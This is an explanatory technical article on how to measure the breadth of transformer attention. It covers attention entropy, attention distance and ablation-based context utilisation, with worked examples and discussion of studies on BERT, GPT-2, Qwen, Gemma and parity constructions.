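# Attention entropy, attention distance and context utilisation as measures of how widely transformers integrate information

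## How attention moves information between tokens

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as a sentence or an image cut into patches, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each item. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. A variant of it has since become the standard architecture of large language models (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*).

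Attention moves information between positions in a sequence. Each position receives a weighted mixture of vectors from the positions visible to it, and anyone with access to the model's internals can read the weights. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that inspecting these weights might make models easier to interpret. Researchers have since used them to judge how widely a model integrates its input, meaning how many positions, and how distant, inform a representation or an output. One attention layer links any two positions directly, whereas a recurrent network has to pass information along step by step. How much a trained model uses these direct links has to be measured.

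### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

Before a transformer processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position, numbered from the left. The model looks up a vector for each token and, in the 2017 design, adds a second vector that encodes the position number. Attention needs this second vector because its formula does not depend on token order. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, without position information or a mask, shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way.

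From then on, every position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore describe the stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each term stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward network, and only the attention part moves information between positions.

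### One head's output, computed

The attention part consists of several heads that run side by side. A head multiplies the residual-stream vector at each position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at the receiving position and the keys at the visible positions determine the weights. The values supply the content. For a query at position $i$, the weight on position $j$ and the head's output are

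$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when query and key point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a moderate range, since the dot product of two random vectors with unit-variance entries has a variance of $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave the network with almost no gradient to learn from. The exponentials and the division by their sum make up the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

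Suppose a head has $d_k = 4$, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, and take the query at position 4 of a four-token text. The dot products and value vectors below are invented, with the dot products chosen to give round exponentials.

| Position | Dot product | Score | Exponential | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 6 | 0.6 | (0.1, 0) | (0.06, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | (4, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
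| 3 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.2 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.6) |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) |

The exponentials sum to 10, and dividing each by 10 gives the weights (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1). The head's output is the sum of the last column, (0.56, 0.70). The weights form the fourth row of this head's attention map, the table with one row per query and one column per position.

Softmax gives every visible position some weight, however small, so a count of the positions with non-zero weight would just return the length of the text. The output is a weighted average of the value vectors, so each of its coordinates lies between the smallest and largest values for that coordinate, here between 0 and 4 for the first and between 0 and 3 for the second. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that this averaging reduces "effective resolution", and they gave each layer several heads to offset the loss.

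Language models that generate text also apply a causal mask. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. In every head of such a model, the first row of the map is (1, 0, 0, 0) because the first position can attend only to itself. Models that process a whole sentence or image at once usually leave the mask out.

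### Heads, layers and the feed-forward network

The 2017 model had stacks of six layers, with eight heads in each attention part and 64 numbers in each head's value vector. Later models are much larger. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* gives 96 heads per layer and Elhage and colleagues give 96 layers, which makes 9,216 attention maps for a single input. Any statement about such a model's overall attention therefore summarises thousands of maps.

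Another matrix, the output matrix, maps each head's result back to the width of the residual stream. Implementations usually concatenate the heads' results and multiply once, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head adding its own result separately. More importantly, they observe that choosing where to attend is separable from choosing what to move. The query and key matrices determine which positions a head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves from them and in what form. A large attention weight therefore need not produce a large contribution to the residual stream.

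The feed-forward network, also called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), comes after attention. In the 2017 model, it expands the 512 numbers at a position to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result back to 512. It applies the same operation at every position, without access to the others. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of the word "bridge" in a text about San Francisco. Attention heads bring in information about "Golden Gate" from earlier positions, and the MLP at "bridge" combines the two into a representation of that particular bridge. Elhage and colleagues estimate that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Attention maps don't show the processing that MLPs do at each position.

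By the second layer, the vector at position 3 already contains information from other positions, so an attention weight on position 3 is no longer simply a weight on token 3.

### Weight, content and dependence

Researchers test whether a part of a model or its input matters by ablating or perturbing it and measuring what changes. Ablation means removing or replacing the part, while perturbation means altering it, often only slightly. Beckmann and Queloz describe an intervention in which researchers fixed an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model responded that it was the bridge. The intervention showed that the feature influences the output, which a correlation between the feature and texts about the bridge could not have shown.

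The result of an ablation depends on the method used. In the worked example, setting the contribution of position 2 to zero changes the head's output from (0.56, 0.70) to (0.16, 0.70). Masking position 2 before the softmax instead increases the remaining weights to 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. The output becomes roughly (0.18, 0.78), so the second coordinate changes even though position 2 contributed nothing to it. A third method, which Elhage and colleagues use to isolate particular paths through a model, is to save a head's output in one run and insert it in the next, with the attention patterns frozen.

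Null results also need careful interpretation. Elhage and colleagues point out that one head may place no weight on a token because another head already performs the same function. By the same reasoning, deleting one of two redundant heads could leave the output almost unchanged even when the information they carry is essential.

The phrase "what the model attends to" can mean where a head puts its weight, what content it transfers, or what the output depends on, and in the worked example these are all different. Position 1 gets most of the weight, 0.6. Position 3 supplies most of the content, with a contribution of length 0.6 against 0.06 for position 1. What the output depends on is determined by how later layers use the head's result. If they use only its first coordinate, position 2 matters most, since it supplies 0.4 of the 0.56, and position 3 has no effect. The formula allows the three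 answers to differ this much, but they need not do so in real heads, and only measurement can show how often they do.

### Pooling and joint computation

Even complete answers to all three questions would not show what the model does with the information once it arrives. The model might only average many tokens, or it might compute something that depends on them jointly, so that the effect of one token varies with what the others are.

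Parity is the standard example of a task for which a head can gather the necessary information without computing the answer. The task is to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or an even number of 1s. If a head scores all positions equally and each value is the bit itself, the string 1011 gives weights of 0.25 each and an output of 0.75, the proportion of 1s. Turning a 0 into a 1 raises this proportion by the same amount whatever the other bits are. But the same change turns odd into even for some strings and even into odd for others, depending on all the other bits. The head's attention row is also identical for all strings of the same length, so it contains no information about the answer.

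In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer transformer by hand that computes parity, which is whether a bit string contains an odd or even number of ones. In the first layer, a head with uniform weights outputs $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of ones and $n$ is the length, counting one extra token at the front. The MLP, which also receives each position number as a fraction of $n$, then marks the position whose number equals $k$. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and another to even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd or even. The network classified strings of up to 1,000 bits without error, but its margin shrinks as strings grow unless layer normalisation rescales it. The construction proves that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them,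 and the transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on parity did not learn the task.

The second layer is necessary. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that no one-layer transformer computes parity for all input lengths. Their argument uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flipping changes the answer, averaged over all strings of a given length. For parity it equals $n$, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For a function that one layer can compute, it grows at most like $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$. The theorem applies to a single network of fixed size that must handle every length. For one fixed length, even a plain feed-forward network can compute parity.

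One layer with one head is enough to compute majority, which is whether more than half of the bits are ones, because the model only has to check whether the average of the bits passes a threshold near one half. The same flat attention row, which weights every bit equally, gathers all the information needed for majority but is only a first step towards computing parity.

Majority also shows how perturbing one bit at a time can mislead. For strings of 100 bits, its average sensitivity is about 8, and for about 84 per cent of strings no single flip changes the answer. A researcher who flipped bits individually and checked only the final answer would conclude, for most inputs, that the output depends on none of the bits, even though the head has averaged all 100. Examining the underlying score, or altering several bits together, would correct this mistake.

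The three-layer transformer in *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) shows that narrow attention can also mislead. Its earlier layers compute a quantity that depends on $k$, the number of ones in the input. A head in the last layer uses that quantity to concentrate its weight, as sharply as the designer likes, on position $k$, where the value is +1 if $k$ is even and −1 if $k$ is odd. For 101100, which has three ones, nearly all the weight goes to position 3 and the answer is "odd". Flipping any one bit moves that weight to position 2 or 4. Judging by that attention row alone, the model seems to use only one token, but the choice of that token depends on all six bits.

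Attention entropy measures how evenly one row of attention weights is spread, and attention distance measures how far from the query that weight lies on average. Both describe only where a head puts its weight. Measures of contribution multiply each weight by the size of the transformed value vector to describe what content the head transfers. Tests of context utilisation ablate or perturb parts of the input to show what the output depends on. Distinguishing pooling from joint computation also requires changing several tokens in combination and checking whether the effect of one varies with the others.

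## What attention entropy measures

Attention entropy is the Shannon entropy of one row of the attention map,

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij},$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ positions visible to query $i$ and a weight of 0 adds nothing. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. Dividing by $\ln 2$, about 0.693, converts it to bits.

The entropy is 0 when one position has all the weight and reaches its maximum of $\ln n$ when every position has the same weight, $1/n$. Values in between are easier to interpret as $\exp(H_i)$, the effective number of positions, which is the number of equally weighted positions that would give the same entropy. The row (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) from the worked example has an entropy of 1.09 nats and an effective number of 2.97, so it is about as broad as an even split among three positions. Dividing its entropy by the maximum, $\ln 4 = 1.39$, gives a normalised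 entropy of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Entropy depends on the attention weights but not on their positions in the text. Reordering the row to (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6) moves the largest weight from the first token to the query's own position, and the entropy stays at 1.09. Low entropy therefore does not imply local attention. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined both entropy and distance in the language model Qwen3-8B-Base while training it on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. They ranked the tokens of each response by normalised entropy. The fifth with the lowest entropy attended to few positions, but those positions could be slightly farther away than usual, because the attention was concentrated on a few relevant places in a long text.

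### Different rows with the same entropy

Two queries can have nearly the same Shannon entropy even when they distribute their attention very differently. Suppose a query can attend to 100 positions, gives half its weight to one of them and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 99. Its entropy is $\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 99 = 2.99$ nats, or 19.9 effective positions. A query that divides its weight evenly among only 20 positions has an entropy of 3.00 nats.

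Other summaries separate them. The Rényi entropies form a family with an adjustable order $\alpha$,

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \ln \sum_j a_{ij}^{\alpha},$$

which approaches Shannon entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Higher orders let the large weights count for more. At order 2 the effective number is $1/\sum_j a_{ij}^2$, and at infinite order it is 1 divided by the largest weight. A top-k entropy keeps only the $k$ largest weights, rescales them to sum to 1 and applies Shannon's formula. One can also skip entropy altogether and count how many positions it takes, starting from the largest weight, to reach a given share of the total.

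| Summary of the row | Half on one position, half over 99 | Evenly over 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number, Shannon | 19.9 | 20 |
| Effective number, Rényi order 2 | 4.0 | 20 |
| Effective number, infinite order | 2 | 20 |
| Effective number, ten largest weights only | 1.6 | 10 |
| Positions needed for 50% of the weight | 1 | 10 |
| Positions needed for 90% of the weight | 81 | 18 |

Which row counts as broader depends on the summary. The largest weight dominates entropies of order 2 and above, but by the 90 per cent count, the row containing that weight is more than four times as broad as the other. Reporting the largest weight alongside the Shannon entropy removes most of the ambiguity. Li and colleagues found that the choice between raw and top-k entropy mattered little for their purpose, since both kept low-entropy and high-entropy tokens apart throughout training.

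### From translation to BERT

Researchers were computing attention entropy before most of them worked with transformers. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) studied a recurrent network that translated German into English. For every English word it produced, the network assigned attention weights to the words of the German sentence. Many people assumed that these weights were a word alignment, which links each word to its translation. In an alignment, an English noun links to 1.1 German words on average and a verb to 1.2, so if attention were alignment, it should have low entropy for both.

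In Ghader and Monz's translation network, attention had low entropy for nouns but clearly higher entropy for verbs. The aligned words received 68 per cent of the weight when the network produced a noun and 49 per cent when it produced a verb. For verbs, much of the remaining weight went to adverbs, auxiliaries, subjects and objects, although 14 per cent of it went to punctuation. The network nevertheless predicted verbs with a smaller average error than nouns, and for verbs the error was only weakly related to the entropy, so broad attention was evidently not a sign of poor prediction here. Ghader and Monz concluded that translating a verb correctly requires attention to other parts of the sentence. That is plausible, but they did not test whether the translations got worse without the extra attention.

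Two years later, in *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) applied the measure to BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once and has 12 layers of 12 heads. They ran the model on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens and averaged the entropy of each head. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, had very broad attention and typically gave no single word more than 10 per cent of their weight. When no weight exceeds 10 per cent, the entropy is at least $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats, because Shannon entropy is never less than the negative logarithm of the largest weight. Clark and colleagues described the output of these heads as roughly a bag of vectors for the sentence, which is a simple form of pooling.

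Clark and colleagues also looked separately at one query, the marker token that BERT's preprocessing puts in front of every text. Part of the model's training used the marker's final vector to judge whether two passages belonged together. In the last layer, the entropy of the marker's attention was 3.89 nats, or about 49 effective positions out of 128. They took this to mean that the marker gathers information from the whole input, as its training task would require. The entropy is consistent with that reading but doesn't establish it, because a row that gave just under a third of its weight to one token and spread the rest evenly over the other 127 would also have an entropy of 3.89.

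### The order of averaging

Nearly every published entropy is an average over many attention maps, and the result depends on whether the entropy is computed before or after averaging. If two heads each put all their weight on one token, but on different tokens, each has an entropy of 0, so their mean entropy is 0. Averaging the two maps first gives the row (0.5, 0.5), whose entropy is $\ln 2$, or two effective positions.

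The entropy of an averaged attention map is never smaller than the average of the heads' separate entropies, and for $m$ heads it can be larger by up to $\ln m$. With 16 heads that is 2.77 nats, or a factor of 16 in effective positions. In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used entropy to choose which heads of a network should run more than once. They computed it for each head and then averaged over the layer. Li and colleagues averaged the weights of all heads in a layer and then computed the entropy. The first method describes how narrow the individual heads are, while the second describes how much of the text the layer covers as a whole, which can be a good deal even when all 16 heads are very narrow.

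Averaging over queries has the same problem. A head that always attends to the previous token has an entropy of 0 in every row, but the average of its rows is spread across the whole text. The order also matters when averaging and taking the exponential. Two rows with 1 and 100 effective positions have a mean entropy of 2.30 nats, whose exponential is 10, while the mean of the two effective numbers is 50.5. The figure of 49 positions for BERT's marker token is the exponential of a mean entropy, taken over heads and segments.

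### The effect of input length

The maximum entropy, $\ln n$, rises with the length of the input, and under a causal mask it also differs between the rows of a single attention map. It is 0 for the first token, 2.30 nats for the tenth and 4.85 nats for the 128th. A causal head that spread its weight evenly over a 128-token text would average 3.88 nats across its rows. BERT's marker has almost exactly the same entropy, although its attention is well short of even. Raw entropies from causal and bidirectional models are therefore not comparable.

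Normalised entropy, $H_i/\ln n$, has the same ceiling at every length. (The first row of a causal map is excluded because its entropy ceiling is 0.) But a normalised entropy of $h$ corresponds to $n^h$ effective positions, so the same value means different breadths at different lengths. A value of 0.5 means 10 positions out of 100 and 63 out of 4,000. Chen and colleagues called a head high-entropy if it stayed above 0.5 on 11 tasks, whose average input lengths ranged from 78 to 3,760 tokens. That threshold is about 9 effective positions on the shortest task and 61 on the longest. Conversely, the normalised entropy of a head that always attended evenly to 20 positions would drop from 0.65 to 0.36 as the text grew from 100 to 4,000 tokens. Studies that vary the length should probably also report the effective number of positions.

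Length also acts on the weights themselves. Suppose that all of a query's scores lie between $-b$ and $b$. The numerator of any softmax weight is then at most $e^{b}$, and the denominator, a sum of $n$ exponentials, is at least $n e^{-b}$. So no weight exceeds $e^{2b}/n$, which means that $-\ln a_{ij} \geq \ln n - 2b$ for every position. The entropy is the weighted average of these logarithms, and therefore

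$$H_i \geq \ln n - 2b.$$

The lower limit on the effective number of positions is $n e^{-2b}$, a fixed fraction of the input length. A head whose scores stay within a fixed range therefore has to spread its attention over more positions as the text gets longer.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) calls this dispersion and shows that it is hard to avoid. The paper proves that if the gap between the highest and lowest scores is $\delta$, which is at most $2b$ in the notation above, every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$. It also proves that the scores stay within a fixed range in any network built from softmax attention and feed-forward layers, provided that the input vectors come from a finite set. A finite set of vectors fits inside a bounded region. An attention layer only averages, so its outputs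 stay in that region, and a continuous feed-forward layer maps the region to another bounded one. These bounds hold for texts of any length. The theorem covers heads that see the whole input, but not heads with a fixed window, where $n$ does not grow.

How soon dispersion matters depends on the size of $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$ on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, it ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads, with an average of 5.69. In Gemma 7B the average was 5.82 and the largest value 32.74. If these are gaps between scores as softmax receives them, a head with a gap of 5.69 could give a single token at most 75 per cent of its weight in a text of 100 tokens, and at most 7 per cent in a text of 4,000, even if every other token had the lowest possible score. The limit therefore already restricts an average head at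 ordinary lengths. The theorem eventually applies to every such head, but it barely restricts the sharpest ones at these lengths. For the head with a gap of 14.78, the lower bound on entropy stays below 0 until the text reaches about 2.6 million tokens.

Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. On sets of that size, it concentrated its attention weight on the right item, but as they repeatedly doubled the set size, the weights became closer to uniform. They also asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of longer and longer lists and found that the entropy of its first-layer heads rose. That result is harder to interpret, because the raw entropy of a head rises with list length even if its attention is always uniform. The one-head network is better evidence that attention spreads out as inputs grow, because the correct attention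 weights are known in advance.

Larger query and key matrices can keep attention sharp on longer inputs by widening the gap between scores, though Veličković and colleagues warn that this encourages overfitting. They propose adjusting the softmax temperature at inference, which in effect multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on the input, and they describe this as ad hoc. Putting all the weight on the highest score would guarantee sharpness, but on long inputs the highest score often belongs to the wrong item. The bound also implies that if the multiplier grows in proportion to $\ln n$, a position with a large enough lead can keep most of the weight at any length.

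### Whether entropy rises or falls with depth

Published accounts disagree about how entropy changes from the first layer to the last. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* states that entropy tends to be lower in early layers and is often higher in later ones. It attributes this to empirical studies but names no model or data. BERT does not fit this pattern, since Clark and colleagues found heads with particularly broad attention in its first layer.

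*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) measured raw attention entropy in three models trained on grid puzzles, using one small puzzle and one large one, and the pattern across layers differed between models. In Qwen3-1.7B, entropy began at 4 to 4.4 nats and fell in the last layers. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, it began at 5.5 to 6 nats, dropped quickly to between 2 and 3, and dropped again around layer 20. The third model, T5Gemma, has a separate encoder for the input, and the entropy of its decoder's attention to the encoder depended on the size of the training grids. After training on small grids, it stayed between 4.6 and 6.3 nats through most of the layers. After training on large grids, it fell steeply from the middle layers onwards and ended near 1 nat,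 which is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over fewer than three positions.

Chen and colleagues measured the normalised entropy of the last token in Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA3.2-1B on their 11 tasks. In all three models, it fell sharply in the first layers, rose and then fell through the middle layers, and rose again before a final decline. Someone comparing only two parts of the curve could therefore find either a rise or a fall.

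The choice of model explains only some of the disagreement. T5Gemma shows that one architecture can produce two different profiles, and the two 2026 studies both describe Qwen3-1.7B but agree only about the end of its profile. Nishat and colleagues had fine-tuned the model and averaged over many queries, whereas Chen and colleagues used the base model and a single query. Entropy also depends on the stage of training. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with 573 million parameters from scratch, entropy generally fell over time, and the heads in the deep layers diverged from one another earlier than those in the shallow layers.

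For a given query and input, every layer with full attention has the same number of visible positions, $n$, and therefore the same maximum entropy, $\ln n$. Dividing by $\ln n$ scales every layer's entropy by the same factor, so it cannot turn a fall between layers into a rise, and the maximum cannot explain the change. The maximum could matter when researchers average over inputs of very different lengths, because long inputs count for more in an average of raw entropy, or when a model alternates between layers with a short window and layers with full attention.

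Special tokens are a more likely explanation for the dip in entropy in the middle layers. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention goes to the tokens that separate passages. If half of a row's weight sits on two separators and the rest is spread evenly over the other 126 tokens, the entropy is 3.46 nats instead of 4.85. Entropy in these layers would therefore fall by more than a nat even if the heads attended evenly to all ordinary words. In the language models of Chen and colleagues, too, the low-entropy heads were mostly heads with an attention sink, and removing the first token before computing entropy could change their profile considerably. Nishat and colleagues also calculated entropy differently for T5Gemma. They counted only the attention within the test puzzle and rescaled it, so the result excluded any weight on tokens elsewhere.

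None of these studies computed a profile both with and without special tokens on the same model, texts and queries, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement those tokens cause. The evidence does not yet support a general rule about how entropy changes with depth, but heads with very broad attention have repeatedly been found in the first layers. BERT has them there, and the four heads of Qwen3-0.6B that Chen and colleagues classed as high-entropy are all in its first two layers.

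### How stable a head's entropy is

Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that a head's entropy is a fixed trait, which would let researchers measure it once and rely on it afterwards. They mapped the average entropy of every head in Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B and found very similar patterns. Both models have 28 layers of 16 heads, although the larger model's residual stream has twice as many dimensions. LLaMA3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads, had a different pattern. Chen and colleagues infer that the patterns are closely related to the architecture.

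The comparison does not isolate architecture, because the two Qwen3 models also share a developer and model family, and the LLaMA model differs from them in all three respects. Heads within a layer are also interchangeable, because swapping two of them together with their matrices does not change the function the network computes. Two models that began from unrelated random weights would therefore have no reason to develop a broad head in the same numbered slot. If the match holds head by head, something besides the number of layers and heads must have produced it, perhaps related starting weights or a shared training procedure. Training two models of the same shape from different random weights would show how much of the match remains.

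Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, emphasise by contrast that a head's entropy can vary with the input. They wanted to speed up models on long texts by computing only part of each attention map, and they used entropy to decide how much of each head to compute. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, they found rigid heads, whose entropy stayed below $10^{-5}$ nats throughout the input, and dynamic heads, whose entropy rose above that threshold and fluctuated. To stay below the threshold, a row of the attention map must place less than a millionth of its weight outside its highest-weighted position. In Llama, the same head could be rigid on one text and dynamic on another, so Xu and colleagues argue that a classification made in advance will not hold.

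To save computation, however, Xu and colleagues compare texts using a compressed attention map. They cut each text into segments, represent each segment by the largest and smallest entries of its query and key vectors, and combine several small attention maps made from these. In the published pseudocode, the combined map takes the larger of two values at each entry, so its rows can sum to more than 1. If one map puts all of a row's weight on one segment and the other puts it all on a different segment, the combined row is (1, 1). The entropy formula then returns 0, although the weight is split. A change of type in the compressed map is therefore weaker evidence than a change in the full map. The rule is also sensitive to length, since a single segment above the threshold makes a head dynamic and longer texts contain more segments.

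The two groups' findings conflict less than they seem to. Of the 448 heads in Qwen3-0.6B, Chen and colleagues list four whose normalised entropy stayed above 0.5 on all 11 tasks and three whose entropy stayed below 0.06 on all of them. The other 441 were intermediate or changed with the task. An average over many inputs can have a stable pattern even when most individual heads vary from text to text, so a researcher who wants to know how broadly a head attended on a particular input has to measure it on that input.

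### Attention entropy and the entropy of predictions

Language models also produce a probability for every token in their vocabulary, and the entropy of that distribution measures how uncertain the next token is. Papers sometimes call both this output entropy and attention entropy "entropy". The formula is the same, but output entropy is computed over possible next tokens, so its maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, while attention entropy is computed over positions in the text.

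Attention entropy is only weakly related to the model's uncertainty about the next token, at least where someone has checked. Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 over 97,995 tokens generated by their model, so each quantity accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variance in the other. In their examples, the next operation in a calculation may be uncertain even though it rests on two or three earlier statements, and a predictable connecting phrase may draw on many positions.

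*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) measures the entropy of predictions inside the network. The method passes the residual-stream vector after each layer directly through the model's final output step, which gives a provisional distribution over the vocabulary at every depth. In GPT models, the entropy of this distribution started high and decreased gradually. In Gemma models it started low, rose in the middle and fell again near the end, and Llama models followed a similar course with a steeper rise. From these curves alone, a simple classifier could recognise whether a model was continuing a story, counting its words or extracting its subject, with scores of 0.95 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. Prediction entropy is easier to confuse with attention entropy when it is plotted by layer, because attention entropy is also plotted that way, but prediction entropy is calculated without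 attention weights. A falling curve means that the provisional prediction has narrowed to fewer tokens. It does not show how many positions the heads in that layer attend to.

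## What attention distance measures

Attention distance is the average distance between a query and the positions it attends to, weighted by attention. For the query at position $i$ in a text, it is

$$D_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,|i-j|,$$

in tokens. In the worked example, the query at position 4 gives its weights (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) to tokens 3, 2, 1 and 0 places back, so its attention distance is 2.2. The reordered row (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6), which has the same entropy, has a distance of only 0.7.

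Rows with equal entropy can differ in distance by far more than this. A query that splits its weight equally between the tokens 1 and 2 places back has an entropy of $\ln 2$ nats and a distance of 1.5. With the same equal split between the tokens 90 and 100 places back, the entropy is still $\ln 2$ nats but the distance is 95. Rows with equal distance can also differ in entropy. A query with all its weight on the token 50 places back has a distance of 50 and an entropy of 0. One that attends evenly to itself and the 100 tokens before it also has a distance of 50, but its entropy is 4.62 nats.

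Attention entropy and attention distance are partly dependent, because a causal head has only a few tokens close by. Of all distributions over the distances 0, 1, 2 and so on with mean $D$, the geometric distribution has the largest entropy, and its effective number of positions is less than $e(D+1)$. A row with 20 effective positions must therefore have a mean distance of more than 6.3 tokens. This constraint alone should produce some positive correlation between entropy and distance.

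### What indifference to position looks like

A causal head that spreads its weight evenly gives $1/i$ to each of the distances from 0 to $i-1$, so its mean distance is

$$D_i = \frac{i-1}{2}.$$

If a causal head attends equally to every available token, including the current one, its mean attention distance at position $i$ is $(i-1)/2$, which is 13.5 tokens at position 28 and 499.5 at position 1,000. A large distance may therefore mean only that the head's attention doesn't depend on position. Averaged over every query in a text of $n$ tokens, this baseline is $(n-1)/4$. Without a causal mask it is close to $n/3$, because queries near either end can attend to tokens at the other end. Raw distances from texts of different lengths, or from causal and bidirectional models, need to be compared with their own baselines.

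Early queries in a causal model can only have short attention distances because few tokens precede them. Aggarwal (2026), in *Prism Transformer*, therefore measured distance only for queries in the second half of a 1,024-token context, so that each had at least 512 earlier tokens available. This raises the mean distance under uniform attention from about 256 tokens to 384. Unlike entropy, distance is linear in the attention weights, so averaging the heads' distances gives the same result as averaging their attention maps first. Aggarwal relied on this property to compare layers with different numbers of heads.

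### Windows, centres of mass and image patches

A few distant tokens can dominate a head's mean attention distance. Suppose one head always attends to the token 500 places back, while another gives 95 per cent of its weight to the query's own position and 5 per cent to a token 10,000 places back. Both have a mean distance of 500 tokens. But restricting them to the most recent 1,024 tokens would leave the first head unchanged and stop the second from attending to the distant token.

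The share of weight outside a window distinguishes these two heads. For a window of $w$ tokens, including the query's own position, the share is

$$N_i(w) = \sum_{j \le i-w} a_{ij}.$$

The share of attention weight outside the window is 0 for the first head and 0.05 for the second. This measure also needs a baseline, because uniform attention puts $1-w/i$ of its weight outside the window once $i$ exceeds $w$. With a 1,024-token window and a text of 32,768 tokens, that share is 97 per cent for the last query and about 86 per cent on average across all queries.

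The centre of mass of a row is the weighted average position, $c_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,j$. In a causal model, it lies $D_i$ tokens behind the query. In a bidirectional model, its distance from the query can be less than $D_i$, because offsets to the left and right cancel. For example, if a query splits its attention equally between the tokens 10 places to its left and 10 places to its right, the centre of mass is at the query's own position but the attention distance is 10. Some papers use the term loosely. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Jeon and Ham, 2026) uses "centre of mass" for the average of $|i-j|$, which is the attention distance.

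For images, the usual measure replaces $|i-j|$ with the straight-line distance between two patches on the grid. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) divide this distance by the diagonal of the grid, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. They leave out the classification token, which has no position in the image, and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. On their grid of 8 by 8 patches, a head that attends equally to every patch would score 0.42.

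### Distance in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured distance and entropy in GPT-2 small, a causal language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They used 10,000 sentences from an English Wikipedia corpus with an average sentence length of 27.7 tokens, and excluded attention to the first token, which received 57 per cent of the weight on average. Distance was greatest in the deepest layers, although heads within a layer could differ greatly. Distance and entropy had a correlation of 0.61 across all heads.

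The first two layers had longer attention distances than the next three. Vig and Belinkov suggest that this is because many heads in the first two layers had high entropy. If so, the longer distances in those layers reflect diffuse attention more than attention focused on distant words.

One head in the middle of the network had the highest mean distance of any head, 14.2 tokens, but one of the lowest mean entropies, 0.41, which is about 1.5 effective positions if the entropy is in nats. It concentrated on individual words in repeated phrases, which often occur far apart. Attention spread evenly across an average sentence would give a distance of only about 13 tokens at the last position, with far higher entropy.

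Vig and Belinkov calculated the distance of 14.2 by excluding attention to the first token and dividing the total weighted distance by the total remaining weight. A query that gave nearly all its attention to the first token therefore hardly affected the result. The figure mostly reflects the queries that gave more attention to other tokens, rather than the head's behaviour on an average token.

They also found that heads with longer distances put less of their weight on pairs of words in a grammatical dependency, such as a verb and its subject, with a correlation of −0.73. But 42 per cent of adjacent tokens are in such a relation, against 2 per cent of tokens 10 places apart, so a head can match many dependencies just by attending to nearby tokens. The head with the highest match, 0.42, attended to the previous token almost regardless of the text. The correlation is therefore weak evidence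 that short-range heads track grammar.

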